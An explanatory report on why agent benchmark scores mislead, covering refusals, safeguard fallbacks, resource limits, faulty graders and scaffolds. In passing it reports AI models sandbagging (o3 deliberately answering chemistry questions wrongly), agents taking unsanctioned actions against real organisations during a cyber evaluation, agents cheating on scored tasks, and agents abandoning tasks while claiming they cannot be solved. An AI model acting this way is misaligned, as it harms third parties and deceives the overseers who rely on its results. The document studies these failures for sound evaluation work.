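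They therefore had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four classes:

- no refusal, where the agent makes an earnest attempt;
- partial refusal, where it shows some reluctance but makes real progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so;
- critical refusal, where it persistently refuses and never attempts the task.

The language model correctly classified 99% of 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. Reading whole transcripts matters because an agent may refuse at first and then comply. B4's apologies would count as critical refusals, while A1's letter of resignation would probably count as an indirect one.

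After this check, Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it can't be solved. The wider definition covers more soft refusals, but it may also include agents that tried everything they knew and honestly reported that they had failed.

The distinction matters if evaluators rerun the attempts that ended in refusal, which the guide suggests as one use of the results. Rerunning an attempt that the agent refused at the start replaces one that never took place, but if the agent worked for hours, got stuck and gave up, a rerun gives it a second chance that other failed attempts don't get. Evaluators could avoid this bias by changing the prompt or the safeguards and rerunning every attempt.

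### When a refusal is the correct result

A company that wants to use a model for its own security work needs to know how often the model will do the job, so for that company a refusal is a real failure, even if the model has the skill to do the work.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, made this a practical problem for public leaderboards. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, classifiers screen each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged prompts. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 through its API (the interface for other software) get a refusal unless they switch on the same fallback, so the public product's response to a flagged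 prompt depends on how it is accessed and set up.

Evaluators handled this differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a combined index, let Opus 4.8 answer flagged prompts and reported that this happened in about 8% of tasks. For the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The first figure is a share of tasks and the second a share of tokens, so comparing them can't establish whether the safeguards intervened less often.

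Vals AI, another company that tests models, says in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it used a fallback because it found a high rate of refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also gives the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

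If both GPQA scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 85% of the refused questions correctly. Fable 5 is the stronger model, so it could presumably have answered most of them too. The lower score accurately reflects what an API user without a fallback would get, but it greatly understates Fable 5's ability.

The results for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, another test in the suite, are much harder to interpret. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 tasks with help were solved (16%). The tasks with help may have been harder, or the fallback models may have been worse at them. Without its safeguards, Fable 5.1 could in principle have scored anywhere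 from 11% to 85%.

A score with safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic later re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model then scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's own software benchmark, about ten points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. The lower score accurately reflected the performance customers got at the time, but it was not evidence that Fable 5 had become worse at programming.

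Publishing both scores and the number of tasks affected lets readers choose the score that fits their question. The Institute similarly recommended that evaluators report their checks for refusals and other faults alongside the results.

### Testing with the safeguards switched off

An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do with a model has good reason to remove its safeguards. An attacker may find a jailbreak or steal the model, and the filter and refusals would then offer little protection.

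Outside evaluators need the developer's help to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises a code whose signatories agree to give independent evaluators access to model versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The UK AI Security Institute has such access as a trusted testing partner. It runs some cyber tests with the developers' classifiers switched off to measure the model's underlying ability.

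Switching off a classifier removes only one cause of refusal. A model that learned to refuse during training, as B4 apparently did, would still refuse, and an agent that gives up too early would still give up. Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts even when they test without safeguards.

This kind of access is also risky, because the agent under test has fewer restraints than the public version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

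### Deliberate underperformance

Refusing is different from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. An agent that refuses usually makes it obvious that it isn't trying, while a sandbagging agent gives a wrong answer that may look like an honest mistake. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found, for example, that OpenAI's o3 deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly after reading that a high score would count against it.

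Soft refusals can be hard to distinguish from deliberate underperformance. An agent that says a task is impossible may believe it, may have stopped trying too soon, or may know that the claim is false. Only the last would be deliberate underperformance, but the agent's visible messages could be identical in all three cases.

An evaluator can count refusals, which puts an upper limit on how many successes they could be hiding. But if a model may be sandbagging (failing on purpose), any failed attempt could be one it was able to complete, so the score sets no upper limit on its ability. More attempts won't help if the model fails deliberately every time.

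An intention to fail might show in a model's private reasoning, as it did with o3. The Institute did not look for sandbagging in its nine models, and GPT-4.1 did not read their reasoning. The study is good evidence that some models refused, but it doesn't show whether any failed on purpose.

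## Containers killed for lack of memory: Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment

An attempt can also fail because the computer hosting it shuts it down, which may happen if the agent uses more memory than the evaluator has allowed. On a programming benchmark, the agent needs memory to install software, compile programs and run tests.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the best evidence on these crashes. Anthropic ran one agent on the same tasks with increasing amounts of memory and processing power, and recorded the crashes and scores. Unlike the UK AI Security Institute in its work on refusals, Anthropic removed the obstacle and reran the tasks, so its experiment shows how much the score changed.

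### Guaranteed memory and the hard limit

The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line. According to Epoch AI, each task is a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. The contributors of the tasks specified how much memory, processing power and time each one should get, based on what they had used.

Anthropic ran the containers with Kubernetes, a program that distributes containers across a group of machines. Kubernetes accepts two memory settings for each container. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* defines the request as the amount reserved for the container, and the limit as the most it may use. If the machine has memory to spare, a container can use more than its request, up to its limit.

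A container that reaches its processor limit slows down, but Kubernetes kills one that exceeds its memory limit, as DZone explains. Recent versions of Kubernetes kill every process in the container, according to CloudBolt's *So You Want to Be a Wizard*. The agent then loses its working environment, whereas an ordinary error message would have let it try something else.

Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory. An agent uses 1.2 GB for most of an hour, but its compiler needs 2.1 GB for one second. If the container's memory request is 2 GB and its limit is 6 GB, it will probably survive. If both are 2 GB, Kubernetes kills it and the task fails.

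Anthropic had set the two numbers equal. Its staff noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The leaderboard used a different hosting provider, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation. Anthropic and the leaderboard followed the same specification, which gave an amount of memory but no rule for how strictly to enforce it.

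### Six settings, one agent

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no cap. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
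| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the extra resources had no effect. The six-point rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while the two-point rise could easily be.

In the middle row, tripling the resources removed 3.7 points of errors, about two thirds of the total, but the score did not rise significantly. So it is probably not true that almost every crash had hidden a success, although the first and last rows alone would suggest it, since errors fell by 5.3 points between them and the score rose by 6.

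Anthropic's explanation is that most of the attempts that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. In these attempts, the agent explored until it ran out of resources and lost its container, but it was never heading toward a correct solution.

The p-value alone is weak support for this explanation. On a two-sided test, a rise of two points with p = 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If every avoided crash had become a success, the score would have risen by 3.7 points, which is also within the margin of error. Anthropic's observations of the crashed attempts are stronger evidence.

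When the cap was removed entirely, rather than set at three times the specification, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four. Even if every avoided crash became a success, more than half of that rise must have come from attempts that wouldn't have crashed under the cap. Anthropic attributes the rise to methods that only work with ample resources, such as installing large packages, starting resource-heavy subprocesses and running test suites that need a lot of memory. Too few resources can also make these methods fail without a crash, for example when an agent short of processing power runs out of time.

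The error rate therefore overestimated hidden capability at first, when most crashes were in attempts that would have failed anyway, and underestimated it later, when the extra resources helped attempts that hadn't crashed.

### Heavy and light methods

In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several uncertain quantities depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works when the memory limit is generous, but when it is tight the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which takes much less memory.

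An agent that relies on pandas can fit a Bayesian network on an ordinary laptop, so a score of zero understates its skill at statistics. But the zero is informative if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can work on a small machine, since it could have chosen a method that used less memory. Anthropic considers both abilities worth testing, but warns that a single score is hard to interpret without knowing which resources the agent had.

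Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount and the hard limit separately. The limit should be high enough to prevent most accidental crashes, but low enough that the score differs from the score under strict enforcement by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests a limit of three times the specification. Awkwardly, the limit this rule allows depends on sample size, because with enough attempts even a two-point rise would be statistically significant and the limit would have to be lower.

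Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points until evaluators document their set-ups. Sampling error accounts for one or two points, and hardware differences add to that.

### A smaller effect on SWE-bench

Anthropic repeated the test on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, using 227 problems with ten attempts at each and varying only the memory. With five times the usual memory, the score was 1.54 points higher, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts. Anthropic reports no p-value for this difference, but the score rose with each increase in memory. It expected a smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench because fixing a bug usually takes less memory. The six-point difference on Terminal-Bench therefore can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks.

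They also may not apply to other companies' models. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in several Claude models, though its size varied. It says the trends seem to hold for other models but that it hasn't tested this rigorously.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) later ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2 with and without the memory and time limits. They tested six Claude models and seven models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. All 13 scored higher without the limits, by an average of 5.6 points. The gains ranged from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2.

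The weakest models gained little from extra resources. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rose from 41.6% to 43.4%, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.9% to 83.1%. This makes sense if extra resources mostly help an agent that knows how to use them. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so small differences between models' gains are not reliable.

Gupta and colleagues removed the memory and time limits together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. The time limits probably mattered, because most of the gains came from a handful of tasks on which agents repeatedly timed out with the limits but reliably succeeded without them.

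### Time limits and slow replies

Time limits end far more attempts than memory limits do. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the same 89 tasks, and found that more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The grader still checks whatever a timed-out agent leaves behind, and it passed 11.8% of the timed-out attempts it graded.

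Buchanan and colleagues tested the effect of time limits by giving some agents up to 32 times as long. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, than with Terminus-2, a simpler one supplied with the benchmark. Most of that gap disappeared with the longer limit. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. Terminus-2 was slower, which had made the models look much less capable than they were, although a user who needs the work done quickly would still notice the difference in speed.

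Some tasks remained unsolved even with the longest time limit. Few agents still ran out of time at that limit, apart from those using small Qwen models, so lack of time can't explain most of these failures.

The time limit also includes the time an agent spends waiting for the model to reply. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect formally. A model's developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, which an outside evaluator can't easily do. Gupta and colleagues' logs showed other delays, which came from retrying requests that a service had rejected and from slower software downloads when several containers shared one machine's network connection.

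Slow replies affect some agents more than others. In time-limit experiments with *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the median run by a GPT model spent 93–99% of its time in calls to the model, compared with 32–73% for the Claude models. If replies take 20% longer than usual, an agent that spends 95% of its time on these calls gets through about 16% less work before a fixed limit, while one that spends 50% gets through about 9% less. Slow replies could therefore change the ranking of agents as well as lower their scores.

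### Missing packages and tool errors

An agent may have enough memory and time but lack a program it needs. Transluce, a research organisation that builds software for reading transcripts, found the 10% gain mentioned earlier from installing missing Python packages on a cybersecurity benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues also cite work by Epoch AI and conclude that adding missing tools often improves performance by more than 10%.

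Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, found a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues recount that Claude Code crashed in some containers because they lacked a small package called procps. In another task, the software detected all of the host machine's processor cores and started so many compilation jobs at once that it ran out of memory. Z.ai installed the package, limited the visible cores and made similar repairs to the other tasks' containers. Claude Opus 4.5's score then rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. Because the repairs didn't alter the instructions, the 5.5-point gain is a fairly direct estimate of how much the faulty containers had lowered the score, at least with that scaffold.

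Counts of tool errors are much harder to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which tool errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks. Some of those errors come from faulty tools, but an agent can also cause an error by sending a tool the wrong instructions. Agents also often recover from errors, so an evaluator would need to know how common errors are in successful attempts.

Some apparent errors are part of ordinary work. The search command grep returns an error code when it finds nothing, and a test program returns one when a test fails, which may be what the agent wanted to know. Gupta and colleagues excluded these harmless cases when they counted tool errors.

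### Whose fault a crash is

Evaluators disagree about how to score attempts that the infrastructure interrupts. Gupta and colleagues count them all as failures, because leaving them out can inflate a score. *TraceBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the cause of a fault in recorded data, restarts attempts that end because of an API outage or a container that won't start. Buchanan and colleagues left interrupted attempts out of their breakdown of failures by agent. These made up about 27% of the original total, compared with Anthropic's 5.8%.

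Memory is a difficult case for any of these rules because the agent's own decisions affect how much it uses. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports an example from eight-hour research tasks. The agents declared their work complete early, then ran the scoring script repeatedly to use up the remaining budget. Each run took more memory, until the operating system stopped the largest program on the machine, which was the agent itself. Raising the memory limit helped but did not solve the problem.

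*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of making programs run faster, excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure but still scores runs in which the agent caused a memory shortage. This rule is sensible for a benchmark about efficiency, but it would be harsher on bn-fit-modify, where the agent caused the shortage just by installing standard packages.

### What Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed

Terminal-Bench 3.0, a new and harder set of 74 tasks, came out in July 2026. The best model passed about 34% of attempts. Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that some agents had failed because the benchmark gave them too few resources for the work. These tasks had passed all the checks before release, and reviewers only noticed the pattern when they looked at attempts across the whole set.

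Version 4.0 followed in August. Terminal-Bench's maintainers raised the memory and processor allowances and gave every task the same limit of eight hours. They fixed 19 tasks whose instructions, containers or graders were faulty (wrong graders are the subject of the next section). They also removed eight tasks, which left 66:

- two that all the latest models solved in five out of five attempts;
- two that models refused to do;
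- two whose solutions were public;
- two with unresolved problems of quality or compatibility.

Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's February report, devised the method for setting the new limits and ran the experiments. But the maintainers seem to have used the method for a different purpose. In February, Anthropic looked for the highest limit that kept the score close to the one under strict enforcement. That rule would have left Terminal-Bench 2.0 almost four points below its uncapped score. For version 4.0, the maintainers first ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the final results. This brings the benchmark closer to measuring what an agent can do with ample resources, but makes it less informative about whether the agent can manage with few.

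The table compares the scores of six models that used the same scaffold on both versions. The version 3.0 scores come from Terminal-Bench, and the version 4.0 scores come from a leaderboard published by Snorkel AI.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% |
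| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Most of these changes are no larger than the margins of error on the version 4.0 scores, which are about three to four points. Fable 5 is the exception, and removing tasks can't account for its whole rise. Its version 3.0 score equals solving 25 of the 74 tasks. Even if it had always failed the eight removed tasks, it would have solved 25 of the remaining 66, or 37.9%. The other 6.6 points must come from the repaired tasks, the larger allowances, different model settings or chance, and the published scores don't separate these effects.

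The maintainers treat a change in an agent's resources as a change to the test itself. Under their numbering system, any such change requires a new major version, and every model must attempt the tasks again. When they correct a grader, they only have to regrade the old attempts.

Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, according to Terminal-Bench. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the model's maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 still had trouble with both the time limit and the output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not enabled outputs of up to 128,000 tokens and acknowledge that doing so might have helped, so Sonnet 5's score of 12.4% may still be too low.

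## Faulty tasks and graders: the audit of τ-Bench Airline

An agent can finish a task correctly and still score zero if the grader compares its work with a wrong answer. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 customer-service tasks in τ-Bench Airline for mistakes of this kind and judged half of the tasks faulty.

### A customer, a policy and an answer key

The company Sierra developed τ-Bench to measure how reliably agents can serve customers. In the airline version, a second language model plays the customer and follows private instructions about what to ask for. The agent talks with this customer over several turns, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow a written policy. Each task has an answer key, a fixed list of the actions the agent should take.

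The policy often requires the agent to refuse requests. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses a later version called τ²-bench, reduces the cancellation rule to four conditions. The agent may cancel a booking only if the customer made it within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. A customer who wants to cancel a cheap ticket because their plans changed meets none of these conditions, so the agent should refuse even if the customer keeps asking.

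The usual score is pass^5 (success in all five attempts), which is very sensitive to faulty tasks. If the simulated customer misreads its instructions half the time, and the agent can't pass when that happens, a perfect agent would pass 50% of its attempts but have a pass^5 of about 3%.

### How the auditors found suspicious tasks

Kirgis and colleagues had results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all using a simple scaffold from Sierra. They looked first for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for tasks on which the more capable models failed relatively more often. The second pattern is a good warning sign of a faulty task, because better models should do better on a sound one. For example, if the answer key includes an action that the policy forbids, a model that follows the policy carefully will fail, while a careless one may pass.

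The auditors used these patterns to write instructions for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed attempt, a judge received the transcript, the policy and the answer key. It first checked whether the agent had broken the policy or ignored what the customer wanted. If so, it attributed the failure to the agent. If not, it looked for a fault in the task: an answer key that contradicted the policy or the database, or that accepted only one reading of an ambiguous request. The judges had to cite evidence from the transcript. People then checked each task and made the final decision.

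Because the judges read only failed attempts, this procedure was good at finding faults that make agents fail. It would tend to miss tasks that an agent can pass despite doing the wrong thing.

### What was wrong with the 25 tasks

Nine tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the policy. In one, the key included cancelling a basic economy ticket even though the customer met none of the conditions for cancellation, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. Four others also included a forbidden cancellation. Three had the agent issue a travel certificate as compensation without the change or cancellation that the policy required, and the last had it change a destination, which the policy didn't allow.

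Eight tasks have ambiguous instructions. In one, the customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't specify which. In three others, the simulated customer strays from the script, for example by cancelling a booking instead of asking for a certificate. The agent then does what the customer asks and ends up with the wrong records. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) explains that, in general, if a grader relies on a detail that the task left out, the score reflects guesswork.

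The other eight had database or grading errors. One task requires upgrading a passenger's cabin, but the tool for doing so changes only the price. In another, the passenger's date of birth in the answer key differs from the one the agent's tool returns, so an agent that copies the record is marked wrong.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar grading fault in τ²-bench. A customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also takes all five expected actions and leaves the database in the right state. But the grader marks the whole attempt as a failure because it searches the final reply for the text "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

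### Why the score doubled

When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the 25 faulty tasks, average pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, a gain of 19.2 percentage points. They describe the agents' capability as under-elicited by nearly 50%, which is a relative figure (20.8 is 48% below 40.0).

No agent solved anything new between the two figures. The full benchmark has equal numbers of kept and dropped tasks, so its score is the plain average of the scores on the two halves. If x is the average on the dropped half:

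(40.0 + x) / 2 = 20.8, so x = 1.6

The agents therefore had a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the tasks that the auditors removed. With 13 models and 25 tasks, each half has 325 combinations. This works out to about 130 reliable passes on the kept tasks and about five on the removed ones. Almost all of the change in score comes from dividing roughly the same number of passes by 325 instead of 650.

Removing any 25 tasks that almost no model passes would have had the same effect, even if the tasks were sound and just very hard. Evidence that the tasks were faulty therefore has to come from reading them, not from the doubling, and much of it is easy to check, like the two dates of birth.

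We do not know how the agents would have done on repaired versions of the 25 tasks. If they had failed all of them, pass^5 over the full 50 would be 20%, and if they had passed every one every time, it would be 70%. Applying the 40% figure to all 50 tasks assumes that the repaired tasks would be exactly as hard as the others. The audit does show that 20.8% is not a sound estimate of the share of sensible customer requests that these agents handle reliably.

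The doubling also doesn't apply to the average success rate per attempt. An ambiguous task that an agent passes in half of its attempts adds a lot to that average but almost nothing to pass^5, so removing the task would raise the average less than it would raise pass^5.

### How far the auditors agreed

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had already examined the same benchmark by hand. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis, so comparing the two teams' findings is informative.

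| Comparison | Tasks flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement over 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual audit and Amazon | 25 and 24 | 20 | 82% |
| Manual audit and GPT-5 | 25 and 35 | 23 | 72% |
| Manual audit and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 and 33 | 24 | 80% |
| Amazon and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 and 33 | 24 | 82% |

The 82% agreement overstates how closely the human teams' judgments matched, because two teams that each flagged about half of the tasks at random would agree on about 50% of them. The human teams did much better than chance but still disagreed about nine tasks. Both teams flagged 20 tasks as faulty, and at least one team flagged 29, so the faulty share is between 40% and 58%, depending on how the disputed tasks are resolved.

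The benchmark's maintainers later reached a similar scale. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. (Not every change need have corrected a fault that made agents fail.)

The model judges found nearly everything the manual audit found, but also raised many false alarms. Only 66% of GPT-5's flags and 73% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's matched the manual audit. An evaluator who deleted every task GPT-5 flagged would have lost 12 tasks that the human auditors considered sound and been left with 15 tasks in total.

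These figures assume the human audit was correct, which may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the human reviewers made their decisions after the judges' first pass and may have been influenced by it. Amazon's check is a cleaner comparison and gives similar results. Sonnet flagged all 24 tasks that Amazon flagged, plus nine others.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tested newer judges on transcripts from agent benchmarks. For one type of flaw, GPT-5.4 found an estimated 70% of the real cases, but only 39% of its flags were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 42% of the cases, but 62% of its flags were correct. The judge that Dubois and colleagues used for refusals got 99% of its labels right, presumably because refusals are easier to recognise. To decide whether an answer key is wrong, a judge has to work out the right answer under the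 policy, which is roughly the agent's own task.

### METR's scoring bug

Grading bugs also affect evaluators who check their tasks carefully. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. Many of the tasks used for this estimate come from HCAST, METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in HCAST's scoring procedure caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

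They don't specify whether the 16% is relative or in points, or whether it refers to the success rate or to the time horizon. The difference is considerable. If the model's true success rate were 60%, a loss of 16 points would leave 44%, while a relative loss of 16% would leave about 50%. (They give the 17% figure for CORE-Bench's strict grading in the same way.)

For comparison, METR (2026) lists Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on its original tasks as 122 minutes, with a confidence interval from 59 to 252 minutes. A 16% error would move the estimate by about 20 minutes, leaving it well inside that interval. Bugs still matter despite this uncertainty, because random errors in individual runs tend to cancel out as evaluators add runs, while a grader that rejects the same correct solution every time keeps lowering the score.

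When METR revised its set of 170 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring function had errors. Some of these faults would have lowered scores and others would have raised them. METR also added 73 tasks at the same time, so we can't determine from the change in its published time horizons how much the repairs affected the results.

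As in the airline audit, METR uses software to narrow down what people have to read. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches help flag attempts that may have cheated, and several people check the flagged attempts before anyone changes a score. According to the same page, METR doesn't publish a time horizon at 99% reliability partly because broken tasks would affect it much more than a time horizon at lower reliability. If 2% of a set of tasks are impossible to pass, no agent can score above 98% on it.

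### Faulty graders that raise scores

A wrong answer key can also reward an agent for doing the wrong thing. On airline tasks whose answer key includes a cancellation the policy forbids, an agent that gives in to a pushy customer may pass where a stricter one fails. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is instructed to press for an exception to the policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to be talked into a violation. The two had roughly the same pass^5, so an airline comparing their benchmark scores would not have seen this difference.

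Scores on programming benchmarks can be too high because the tests are too weak. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites UTBoost, which added tests to SWE-bench, corrected how the grader reads their results, and found incorrect bug fixes that SWE-bench had accepted. Even a correct fix may not be good enough for real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the passing solutions, many of them for poor readability or for ignoring the project's standards. Agents on SWE-bench could also find later versions of the code, which might already contain the fix, in the project's history.

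The largest gap comes from deciding whether cheating counts as success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is far outside the range that METR considers reliable. A low score caused by strict grading may therefore be more accurate.

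Faulty tasks and graders can change how models rank as well as their scores. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* mentions an audit of benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, in which correcting the questions and stored answers could change which method scored higher.

### Whether better benchmarks would make audits unnecessary

One could object that all of this is an argument for building benchmarks properly, and that nobody would need to read transcripts if Sierra had checked its answer keys. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee everything agents will do. That is convincing for cheating, but less so for the faults they found in τ-Bench. For example, a person who tried to solve the task by hand would probably have caught the wrong date of birth.

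Before releasing *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark in the same style, its designers reviewed all 580 tasks by hand after automatic validation and found that 101 (17%) needed correction. They also had a person attempt some of the tasks that every model had failed in every trial, using the agent's tools, and the person completed them. The airline audit had no equivalent of this test, which directly distinguishes very hard tasks from impossible ones.

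Ambiguity in the policy is harder to remove. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* found that the τ³-bench maintainers repaired seven affected tasks by editing the customer's instructions or the answer key, but left the unclear policy clauses unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on the same clause, but the agent should now allow a workaround in one and refuse in the other. Anyone who writes a new task under that clause will have to guess what the maintainers meant.

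Another objection is that somebody has to check the model judges, and that paying a frontier model to read very long transcripts can be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that a judge reads the transcript only a few times, while the agent has to process its growing history at every step. They don't claim that the judges are reliable enough to work alone, and their own figures show that they aren't. False alarms hardly matter on a benchmark of 50 tasks, since each takes a few minutes to check, but they would matter much more if an evaluator with thousands of tasks let the judge delete tasks that nobody had read.

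## One model under two scaffolds: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A scaffold can lower a score even when the tasks and the grader are sound. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter harness. The scaffolds differ in how much information the model can retain from one move to the next.

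### What the games ask of a player

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of new turn-based video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on what the player learned in the earlier ones. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. It reserves 55 games, called the semi-private set, for testing commercial models.

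The score is not a pass rate. For each level the agent completes, ARC Prize compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among people who finished the level:

level score = (h / a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so an agent that loses track late in a game loses much of its score. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last gets 67%, because the last level carries a third of the weight.

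Astra's 62.7% depends on both the levels it finished and the number of actions it took, so it isn't the share of games Astra finished. Astra would have got the same score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline. But ARC Prize observed that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so Astra probably lost more points on unfinished levels than on extra actions.

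### How a scaffold can make a player forget

A language model keeps nothing between one call and the next. At every turn, the scaffold has to send it whatever it needs to know about the game so far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how ARC Prize's official scaffold did this in July:

1. The scaffold sends the model the current picture of the grid and the history of the game.
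2. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and saves the reply, but discards the private reasoning.
4. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the scaffold drops the oldest messages.

Suppose that on its tenth move the agent works out that a blue tile reverses its direction. It can read this rule on the next move only if it wrote the rule in its reply. Otherwise, it can see that it moved but has to work out the rule again. The written rule disappears once its message is among the oldest, unless the agent has copied it into a newer reply.

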